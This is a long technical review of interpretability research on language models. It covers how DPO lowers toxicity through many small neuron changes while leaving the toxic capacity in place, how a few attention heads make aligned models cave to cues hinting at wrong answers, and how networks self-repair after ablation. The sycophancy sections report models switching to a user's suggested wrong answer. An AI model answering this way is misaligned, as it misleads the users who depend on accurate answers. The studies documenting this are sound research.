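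A split this close to half is roughly what random changes would produce. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.004) between how far a neuron's activity fell and how closely its writing direction matched the probe, and they describe the shifts as largely random. Most neurons also have little to do with toxicity. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, like Llama's, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so a neuron can count as writing with or against the toxic direction even when its cosine with that direction is close to zero.

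In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each neuron's change regardless of its sign. After DPO, the neurons that wrote most strongly with or against the toxic direction had changed the most, and those with no clear relation to it had changed little. Both results can be true, because this correlation would miss larger changes in toxicity-related neurons if those changes went up about as often as down.

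### Do four groups of neurons reproduce DPO?

Yang and colleagues then concentrated on the neurons that wrote less along the toxic direction after DPO, and divided them into four groups.

| Writing direction | Activity before DPO | Change after DPO | Share in GPT-2 Medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic | Negative | Falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
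| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the first group. Neurons in the other three groups help reduce toxicity in less obvious ways. For example, a neuron that writes against the toxic direction but has negative activity adds a little toxicity, and raising its activity towards zero removes some of it.

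Patching all four groups together lowered toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2 Medium (121% of DPO's reduction), 0.278 in Llama (85%), 0.260 in Gemma (94%) and 0.138 in Mistral (117%). Patching also lowered word overlap with real Wikipedia text, a measure of language quality, by 5% to 12%, whereas DPO changed it by no more than 2%.

These results are less surprising than they seem. Every neuron that reduces the projection must belong to one of the four groups, so the groups are not mechanisms discovered in the data. The directions of their activity changes also follow from the definition. Yang and colleagues used the trained model to identify which neurons moved against toxicity, then copied only those changes. They acknowledge that this probably explains why the patch can outperform DPO, which also includes the changes in the opposite direction. They also took the averages from the same 1,199 prompts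 that they used for the test.

Patching the selected neurons might not have lowered toxicity, however, because the projection measures only a neuron's direct effect, which later layers could cancel or reverse. The patching experiment includes those layers' responses, and the generated text did become less toxic. It therefore shows that many small changes, selected by their direct effects, can together lower toxicity about as much as DPO does. A useful control would be to patch the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

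The experiment also can't show how much each group contributed to the drop in toxicity, because the researchers added the groups in only one order. In Llama, the four groups are almost equal in size and contribute about equally to the reduction along the probe's direction. But adding them one after another lowered toxicity by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113, so the last group appeared to matter 14 times as much as the first. In Mistral, it is even clearer that the effects don't simply add up. Patching the whole first group, about 71,000 neurons, lowered toxicity by 0.005, while patching the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons lowered it by 0.052.

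The grouping also depends on the choice of a single toxic direction. Yang and colleagues replaced the probe in GPT-2 Medium with three perpendicular directions, each associated with different toxic words, and found that 74.7% of neurons wrote with at least one direction and against another. If the signs were random, 75% would do so. Yang and colleagues present the result as a complication, but it suggests that most neurons have no consistent relation to toxicity, and that labels such as "toxic" and "anti-toxic" mean little for an individual neuron.

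Their final experiment avoids the problem of using the trained model to choose the neurons. They changed the activity of 55% of the original model's neurons by 1% each, lowering it for neurons whose output points along the toxic direction and raising it for those whose output points against it. In every model, toxicity fell at least as low as after DPO, to between 0.125 and 0.241, with some loss of word overlap. This is strong evidence that small, widespread changes are enough to reduce toxicity, but it doesn't show that DPO works this way, since DPO's own changes are much less consistent in direction.

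### Between a few neurons and half the network

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that a behaviour can depend on a moderately small set of neurons. They trained three models with DPO to avoid harmful answers more generally, then selected the 20,000 neurons in each model whose activity had changed most, about 3% to 6% of its neurons. At every generated token, they copied these neurons' activity from the DPO model into the pre-DPO model, rather than using averages.

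On one test set, copying the selected neurons recovered all of DPO's safety improvement in Llama 2, 97% in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The words that the selected neurons promote had no obvious connection with safety, so searching for neurons by the words they promote would probably have missed them.

This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because 20,000 is almost 80 times as many neurons as 256. Chen and colleagues also used a form of training that only rescales MLP activity and leaves the original weights fixed, so it could not make the many small changes to writing directions that Lee and colleagues described in GPT-2.

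*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that preference training works mainly through one middle layer. Chaudhury compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses, replacing all the activity at one layer at a time, and found the largest effect around layer 8 of 16. But replacing a layer's activity also carries over the changes from all earlier layers, so the peak doesn't isolate the effect of layer 8's own weights. A regression also singled out layer 8, but the layer's coefficient was negative, meaning that larger differences there went with smaller gains.

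Other work describes toxicity as a property of directions that many neurons share. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) extracted toxic directions from different layers and found that the five strongest, which came from several middle and late layers, were almost parallel. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports that removing individual toxic writing directions reduces toxicity very little, and argues that combinations of the remaining ones can reproduce the toxic content. This would explain why quieting 256 neurons isn't enough, although a small effect could also mean that the removed neurons contributed little to toxicity.

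Lee and colleagues' broader conclusion, that DPO leaves the ability to produce toxic text in place, has held up better than the focus on a few neurons. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned DPO-trained models on just ten toxic examples, toxicity rose from 0.224 to 0.357 in GPT-2 Medium, 46% of the way back to its original level, and from 0.244 to 0.304 in Gemma-2B, 25% of the way back. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that toxicity may return easily because DPO reduces it through many small shifts and leaves much of the network's toxic capacity in place.

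*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses a stricter method to identify important neurons in models that process both images and text. It finds candidates with a probe, then patches each one and compares the effect on refusals with the effects of 300 control neurons. A candidate counts only if its effect is statistically significant and in the direction the probe predicted. The search then runs again to find backup neurons. This method would guard against treating a neuron's selection by a projection as evidence of a causal effect. But if thousands of neurons each contribute a tiny amount, as they seem to after DPO, testing them one at a time could reject nearly all of them, so the same controls would also have to be applied to groups of neurons.

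## If an attention head behaves differently after training, was it the head that changed?

An attention head can behave differently after training because earlier layers changed its input. The same thing happened to the neurons that promote toxic text in GPT-2. They became less active after preference training, although their own weights barely changed, because their inputs from earlier layers changed.

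Suppose a head at the last position chooses between two earlier tokens, A and B. Its query-key product scores each token by its value along one direction in the residual stream. Both tokens have a value of 1, so each gets half of the attention. Fine-tuning then changes an earlier layer, which now adds 2 to token B's value. The scores become 1 and 3, and after softmax A gets 12% of the attention and B gets 88%, although the head's own weights have not changed.

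Now suppose training also makes the head's query-key product 1.5 times as large. The scores become 1.5 and 4.5, and B gets 95%.

| Attention to token B | Old input | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Old head weights | 50% | 88% |
| New head weights | 50% | 95% |

Comparing only the two finished models shows a rise from 50% to 95%. Of those 45 points, 38 come from the new input alone and none from the new weights alone. The other 7 require both, because the larger weights amplify a difference between the tokens that exists only in the new input.

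Charts of attention before and after fine-tuning show which heads behave differently, but not whether training changed those heads or the layers before them. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, maps the change in every head and finds more attention between query and document in layers 8 to 22. The paper calls this the clearest learned signal, but the map doesn't show which of these changes produced it.

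One way to separate the causes is to run the old and new versions of a layer on the same input. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, do this at every layer of the fine-tuned model:

f′(x) = f(x) + [f′(x) − f(x)]

Here x is the stream in the fine-tuned model, f is the original layer and f′ is the fine-tuned one. The term in brackets is the effect of the layer's own weight changes on the input it now receives. In the table, this is the step from 88% to 95%. Training caused the step from 50% to 88% by changing an earlier layer, so that step appears in the earlier layer's bracketed term and counts here as part of the original layer's output.

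### The same head with a different input

A head can also redirect its attention without any retraining. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong answer. The weights were the same in both cases, so any change inside the model had to come from the prompt.

In Llama-3, much of the effect passed through head 24 of layer 17, which copies whichever option it attends to. The researchers took questions where the passage had changed the model's answer and replaced this head's attention pattern with the one from the neutral run. This raised the probability of the correct option by 42.1 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's entire output raised it by 47.3 points, so most of the head's effect came from where it attended.

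Heads in shallower layers caused much of this shift. They attended to keywords in the passage and changed the vectors at the answer options, which shifted head 24's attention towards the wrong option. When the researchers altered the shallower layers but held the attention of heads like head 24 fixed, the answers changed much less.

### A few heads behind several biases

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, asked whether training changes such heads or the inputs they receive. They studied cues, which are hints towards a wrong option that give no evidence for it. A cue could be a user's remark ("I think the answer is B"), a made-up earlier reply in which the model seems to have picked the wrong option, irrelevant information about that option, or an earlier copy of the question with a wrong answer.

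They measured the effect in two ways. The caving rate is how often the model switches to the hinted option when the cue is added, counting only questions it answers correctly without the cue. Susceptibility is the rise in the hinted option's probability. If a cue raises that probability from 5% to 30% and the correct answer is still the most likely, the model hasn't caved, but its susceptibility on that question is 0.25.

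To find the heads involved, the researchers replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue. They then replaced the outputs of the eight most effective heads together on other questions, which reversed 92% of the switched answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test cases had also been used to select the heads. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight heads reversed only 44%, so the effect was spread over more heads.

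The study calls a head a reader if its strongest attention from the last token falls most often on the letter of the hinted option. It calls a head a writer if patching it reverses many switched answers but its strongest attention usually falls elsewhere. Llama's main writer is head 24 of layer 17, the same position that Sun and colleagues identified in the model's predecessor.

The label "reader" describes where a head attends but doesn't show that the head causes the model's choice, because the model may already be about to choose a letter when the head attends to it. Even without a cue, readers in two models attended most to a wrong option's letter in 22% to 47% of cases where the model chose that option, compared with 4% of cases where it answered correctly. Most of the readers listed for Llama, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B also had almost no effect when patched alone.

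### Putting the old weights back

These heads clearly matter in the aligned models, which are trained to act as assistants. To find out whether alignment had built cue-following into the heads themselves, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output matrices for three readers and three writers into the aligned model, leaving its other weights unchanged. This is a partial reversion, covering two of each head's four matrices.

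Copying the base model's weights into the selected heads barely changed how often the models caved. On a fixed set of questions, the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu-3-8B chose the hinted option 80% of the time with its own weights and 81% to 82% with the copied ones. Gemma-2-2B was tested on questions where it had caved, so it started at 100%, and it fell to between 95% and 99%. Copying a whole attention layer also made little difference, as did copying the key and value matrices that the selected heads in Tulu share with neighbouring heads.

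This null result might only mean that the copying procedure can't change caving. As a positive control, the researchers copied early layers in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned Tulu model into its base, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model, tested in chat format | Chose the hinted option | Correct without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21% | 3% |
| Base with the fine-tuned MLPs of layers 0 and 1 | 57% | 22% |
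| Base with all of fine-tuned layers 0 to 11 | 90% | 72% |
| Fine-tuned model | 80% | 74% |

Copied weights can therefore change this behaviour a great deal. The control also shows that different input from the early layers was enough to make the model follow cues. The readers and writers in Llama are in layers 15 to 20, and in the last hybrid those heads still had the base model's weights, but the model followed cues at least as often as the fully fine-tuned one.

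Gupta and colleagues caution that a copied head still reads inputs from the other layers of the model it is copied into. When they put the base weights into the aligned model, the heads still received the aligned model's vectors. The test therefore shows that these query and output weights don't account for the difference in caving, but alignment may still have changed the heads' behaviour by changing their inputs. Other components may also have compensated for the restored weights.

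The matching retention test puts the aligned heads into the base model. The researchers ran it but consider it weak evidence, because in chat format the two base models answered only 3% and 17% of the questions correctly even without a cue.

### How the prompt format distorted the comparison

The base models' poor accuracy in chat format also complicates the more basic claim that alignment is what makes models give in to cues. A chat template marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, and base models have had little or no training on such templates. Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested rarely answered correctly in one, so they had few correct answers to abandon when given a cue.

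All the models can read plain text, so the researchers repeated the comparison in that format. The table gives caving rates on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: aligned | Chat: base | Chat: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
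| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, alignment seems to have created the problem in Llama and both Gemma models. In plain text, their base versions cave more often than the aligned ones, although the difference in Gemma-2-2B could be chance. Only OLMo-2 caves more after alignment in both formats. Its increase in plain text is no longer statistically significant when the researchers score the models' written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters. Some of the chat figures come from only 31 to 51 test items, each pairing a question with one cue.

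An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attributed susceptibility largely to alignment. Four of its five base models switched answers at most 4% as often as their aligned versions. The team gave both versions identical prompts so that only the weights would differ. But the comparison may still be unfair if only one version has learned to use the prompt format.

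### How little it takes to activate the heads

If the base model already has the heads, training only has to get the model to use them in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In three runs with different examples, the model chose the hinted option on 86% to 94% of the test questions, compared with 80% for the full Tulu model, which was trained on 939,000 examples.

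The same heads were largely responsible for the switched answers. Patching the eight heads previously found in Meta's own aligned Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the switches in the newly tuned models, compared with at most 3% for random heads. Training on just 200 examples of computer code raised caving to about the level of the full model. Training can therefore make a model follow cues in chat format even when it never rewards doing so.

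These runs don't show which weights were responsible, because the LoRA updates covered all the attention and MLP matrices. Two other experiments left every weight of the base model unchanged.

In one experiment, the researchers placed eight turns of ordinary dialogue before each question. The share of hinted answers rose from 22% to 69%. Patching three readers and three writers together reversed 53% of the answer switches caused by the dialogue. Patching only the writers reversed 48%, and patching only the readers reversed 2%. The same text without the chat roles had much less effect. Without the cue, the model answered 41 items, drawn from 11 questions, correctly after either version of the text. With the cue, it switched to the hinted answer on 19 of those items after the dialogue and on none after the text without roles.

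In the other, they calculated the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' streams at layer 12 on prompts without cues, then added this vector to the base model's stream at the last token. The base model then chose the hinted option on 87% of 120 items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model and about 18% for the base model with a random vector. Without a cue, it answered only 40% of questions correctly, against 79% for the fine-tuned model, so the vector reproduced the caving but not the accuracy.

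Both experiments changed the heads' behaviour through their inputs alone. They prove that this route is sufficient, but ordinary fine-tuning may also use others.

### Swapping attention between two training stages

Public checkpoints from several stages of training Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 let researchers study a later and subtler change. Gupta and colleagues compared the models after DPO with the same models after a final stage of RL. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, where the relative change in weights from RL was 45 times smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter version.

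To trace the increase, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the first layer that contains a reader. Layer swapping exchanges weights, but this method exchanges only the numbers that say how much each token attends to each other token. They report the share of the difference that the swap moves:

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own)

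where S is susceptibility and the donor is the checkpoint that supplies the patterns. If the DPO model had a susceptibility of 0.30, the RL model 0.36, and the DPO model with the RL model's attention 0.34, then M would be 0.04/0.06, or 67%.

For suggested answers, M was 72% and 73% in the two directions for Tulu-3-8B, and 61% and 62% for OLMo-2-7B. These figures come from fewer than 60 questions per model, but all the confidence intervals exclude zero. After the swaps, the models still answered correctly when there was no cue.

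The researchers had decided in advance that the middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as any set of layers outside the middle and reader layers. The first controls failed this test in Tulu, where two random sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the middle layers. Both sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer.

The researchers then specified new controls that also avoided this layer, and none of the 20 random sets per model moved as much as 30% in either direction. This supports the claim that the effect is specific to a region of the network, but that region has to include the writer's layer, which the researchers recognised only after seeing the first results.

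Swapping layer 17 alone moved 68% and 64% of the difference in Tulu, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88% and 89%. If the effects of layer 17 and the middle layers were independent, they would add up to well over 100%. The overlap makes sense if the middle layers act partly by changing the writer's input, since that would shift the writer's attention even when the writer itself isn't swapped.

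From DPO to RL, the readers attended to the hinted letter more often, by about 5 percentage points in Tulu and 6 in OLMo. But when the researchers scaled the readers' attention to the cue in one checkpoint to match the other's, susceptibility didn't move towards the other checkpoint at all in Tulu, and moved 36% to 37% of the way in OLMo. A researcher who saw only the increase in attention could easily have credited the readers with the whole effect.

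### Does fine-tuning reuse existing mechanisms?

The idea that fine-tuning mostly strengthens what a network can already do predates this study. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. They found 72 attention heads that reproduced the model's full accuracy of 66% when they replaced every other head's output with its average.

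Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82% on the same task. The original 72 heads, with their fine-tuned weights, scored 73% and 72%, so they still accounted for most of the ability. But when the researchers searched the fine-tuned models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original set, so training had also brought in other heads.

They also inserted the outputs of one group of heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. Those outputs were therefore enough to produce the improvement. But a head's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so the experiment can't show that training improved the heads themselves.

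More recent results have the same limit. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with its instruction-tuned version, using the same wording for the user's opinion. Seven of the ten early heads that carried the opinion most strongly were the same in both models. The average effect of the ten strongest in the tuned model rose from 0.051 to 0.116, on a scale where 1 means that patching the head fully restores the original answer. The later heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed.

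The doubling is probably an overestimate, because choosing the strongest heads in the tuned model favours those whose effects grew. Across all the early heads, the effect in the tuned model rose by only 1.33 for each unit of effect in the base model. Either way, patching can't show whether the heads changed or now receive a stronger signal.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested whether fine-tuning reuses existing heads by measuring which heads mattered most before training as well as after. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to trust a document in the prompt over its own memory when the two conflict. Of the model's 336 heads, seven of the eight most important before training were still in the top eight after either supervised fine-tuning on such conflicts or DPO. For a task that required recalling facts from memory, the top eight were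 entirely different.

Before training, they had also found a direction in the residual stream that separates cases where the model follows the document from those where it follows its memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model lowered the share of answers that followed the document to 43%, compared with 70% for a random direction of the same size. Adding it to the starting model recovered 35% of DPO's gain. So DPO seems to have relied on a signal that the starting model already had. That model had already been instruction-tuned, though, so the pretrained network may not have had the signal.

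Reuse doesn't let us predict which weights training will change. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that mechanisms found in a model's current weights are a poor guide to later updates. The cue-following results are compatible with this view, since the heads that mattered most were not the ones whose weights explained the difference.

### What nobody has located yet

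The weights responsible for the change from base to aligned model could be almost anywhere outside the few matrices that Gupta and colleagues restored. Their positive control points to the early layers, but the 12 layers it copied into the base model make up more than a third of the network, and copying them also made the base model answer questions in chat format. Gupta and colleagues don't report the reverse experiment, putting the base model's early layers into the aligned model to check whether caving falls.

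For the RL stage, the attention swap shows which patterns matter but not which weights produce them. The swapped region also overlaps with the circuit the swap was meant to explain, because two of the three writers in Llama are in layer 15, the highest of Tulu's six middle layers.

Exchanging only the queries moved 46% to 57% of the difference across the two models. In Tulu, adding one fixed vector per layer to the queries at the last token moved about as much, so a large part of the change in the queries was the same for every prompt. But a query is the product of the stream and the query matrix, and training could have changed either. Computing the queries with each checkpoint's matrices on each checkpoint's stream would give the same four cases as the table for tokens A and B.

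The circuit also explains much less outside multiple-choice tests. On trivia questions without options, a user's stated belief sometimes made the model assign a higher probability to a wrong answer than to the correct one. Patching the circuit's heads reversed this in 15.6% of those cases in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching random heads reversed it in up to 7.1% and 5.4%, so most of what shifts these models towards a user's wrong belief on open questions is still unexplained.

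## Why does a network keep working when one component is removed?

When researchers remove a component to test its importance, the network often loses much less performance than they expected. This is partly due to self-repair, in which later components make up some of the loss within the same run. A component can therefore contribute a lot even if removing it lowers performance only slightly.

### Two measures of a head's importance

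An attention head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the correct token's logit. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes everything the head does through later components. If no later component responded, removing a head that adds 0.5 to the logit would lower it by 0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the departure from this prediction:

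self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model to show that two different arrangements can produce such a gap. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit. With erasure, a later component always subtracts whatever the head adds. With backup, a later component adds nothing while the head is working, but adds 1 when the head is removed.

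| | Later component, head intact | Logit, head intact | Later component, head removed | Logit, head removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the head leaves the logit unchanged under both erasure and backup. Under erasure, a researcher can correctly conclude from the ablation that the head had no net effect on the output, but can't see that the head was writing something. Under backup, the same conclusion would be wrong, because the network did rely on the head before it was removed. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to measure what the later components contribute before and after the removal.

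### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The earliest clear case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". One group of heads finds the repeated name, and another steers attention away from it. Heads called name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

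"Interpretability in the Wild" describes name movers, the heads that normally copy the correct name. When these were removed, other heads, called backup name movers, began to copy it instead. The paper also describes negative name movers, which write against the correct name, and speculates that they limit the penalty when the model is wrong.

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts whose correct completion is a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output at the last token with its output on other prompts.

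They expected each ablation to lower the logit of the model's preferred answer by at least the layer's direct effect, since losing a layer should also disrupt the layers after it. For most layers and prompts, the ablation lowered the logit by less. In their examples, removing one attention layer caused a later one, layer 20, to contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

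Late MLP layers also responded. Many of them lower the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, where the responses were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The mix of the two changed with depth. When the researchers removed attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less. In that case, the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response across prompts, so the compensation was close to proportional to that effect.

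The study also tested Wang and colleagues' proposed explanation that self-repair comes from dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which might train the remaining parts to compensate. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate.

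### Repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda instead removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They tested several Pythia and GPT-2 models on a million tokens from the Pythia training data, and larger models such as Llama-7B on fewer tokens. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text. Because most heads matter only occasionally, they examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

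Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to follow simple rules or have a single explanation.

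Because repair is incomplete, removing heads can still show researchers which ones matter for a task. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stay near the top of the list even when their effects are substantially underestimated. The underestimate is more likely to mislead researchers about heads near the cut-off, or about how much a head contributes.

A small number of neurons did part of the repair. When the researchers removed one head from Llama-7B, they found that on more than 40% of the tokens examined, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In most of the models tested, the neurons that contributed most to the repair did so by erasure, as in the toy model. They lowered the correct token's logit before the head was removed, and lowered it less afterwards.

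The neurons that do the most repair vary with the text, so finding them once isn't enough. When the researchers removed a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, and their changes largely cancelled out.

Backup heads may have a different cause. Rushing and Nanda propose that many layers refine a running guess, so the first head able to do a task does it and signals in the stream that it is done. If that head is missing, the stream still indicates that the task is undone, and a later head can do it. Two findings support this idea. The backup name movers copy names on more general text, and they start copying when they receive the stream that normally reaches the name movers. But Rushing and Nanda also report that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups,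 so the idea can't cover every component.

### How normalisation repairs the output

Self-repair can occur even if no later head or neuron changes its output. Before the model calculates its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing one contribution usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the new length enlarges the remaining contributions.

For example, suppose the final stream is the vector (4, 3), which has length 5, and the correct token's logit is ten times the first entry after normalisation, or 10 × 4/5 = 8. A head that contributed (1, 0) has a direct effect of 10 × 1/5 = 2, so one would expect its removal to lower the logit to 6. But removing it changes the stream to (3, 3), which has length 4.24, so the logit becomes 10 × 3/4.24 = 7.07, a drop of 0.93 instead of 2.

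Rushing and Nanda give the general formula for a head with nothing but normalisation after it. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In the example, this gives 1.43 − 2.36 = −0.93. The first term is the gain from enlarging the existing logit. It can be substantial because the whole logit is usually much larger than one head's share.

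Removing a head's output shortens the stream because that output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of the tokens examined when the researchers replaced the head's output with output from other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on every token when they used zeros. Another head is in the last layer, with no attention or MLP block after it. Replacing its output with zeros still sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even where the head had been helping.

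Normalisation made up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. The share was often extreme on individual tokens, so they capped it between 0% and 100% before averaging. They recommend avoiding ablations that set a component's output to zero, or holding the normalisation scale at its original value.

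### Opposition that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a simple explanation. According to the paper, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed signal in the intact network, and their opposition shrinks when ablation removes that signal.

They tested this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. The researchers measured each verdict's margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the incorrect ones. In each model, they found that one or two neurons, which they call the core, contribute much of the verdict. When they replaced the core's activity on each statement with its activity on the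 partner statement, the combined margin for the two statements fell by 53% to 57%.

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without a component. Ahmad and colleagues instead set the core to a series of levels, which they measure on a scale called the dose, λ. If a core neuron has activity a on a statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then setting it to v gives a dose of

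λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two statements. At λ = −1 it has its partner's activity, so its signal is reversed.

On this scale, a researcher who sets a component to zero changes its signal by a different amount on each prompt, without choosing those amounts. Suppose a neuron has activity 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 1. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −0.5 on the true statement, which reverses the signal at half its original strength. On the false statement, it gives λ = 0.5, which leaves half the signal in place. Replacing the neuron's activity with its average value comes closer to λ = 0 overall, but can still be far off on individual pairs.

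### A straight line instead of a switch

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron, or a comparable direction within an attention head or MLP block, contributed to the verdict. To do this, they gave it the activity it would have on the partner statement under the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. Its contribution roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

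Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict. The slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through this direction, and whether the direction reverses the signal's sign.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral has an own value of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398.

| Core's signal | λ | Neuron's contribution on the fitted line |
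|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −0.79 |
| Removed | 0 | −0.39 |
| Reversed | −1 | about 0 |

Removing the signal raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, which would count as compensation in an ablation study. But the neuron still lowers the margin, by 0.39 instead of 0.79, so it hasn't begun to support the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight. The contribution of a backup that switched on only when the core failed would instead stay level at first and then rise.

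Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Fifty-two were counterweights, and the other 16, called relays, had positive slopes and passed the core's signal on. To test the straight line, the researchers fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The share of the variation that the predictions captured (out-of-sample R²) was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

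The weights alone partly predicted which directions would respond most. The researchers compared the core's writing direction with the directions that each later component reads. Closer alignment went with steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82, which supports the idea that the coupling is a standing feature of the network. But alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign, so it can't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also predicted how much a direction matters in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope's steepness.

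Normalisation explains little of these results. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons that the researchers checked. Their intervention replaces the core's activity instead of deleting it, so the stream vector doesn't necessarily get shorter. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, but several counterweights began to support the verdict when the researchers pushed the core's signal far enough in reverse.

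### Do the original backup heads fit this account?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small, using two of Wang and colleagues' name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of these seven as backups. A negative name mover, head 7 of layer 10, had the steepest slope, at −0.886. The next steepest was −0.127.

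A component with a negative slope can still favor the correct answer overall. In Mistral, one direction in an attention head has an own value of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083. It therefore adds about 0.22 to the margin in the intact model and 0.30 when the core's signal is gone. You could reasonably call it a helper that contributes more when the core fails, although its response is still gradual.

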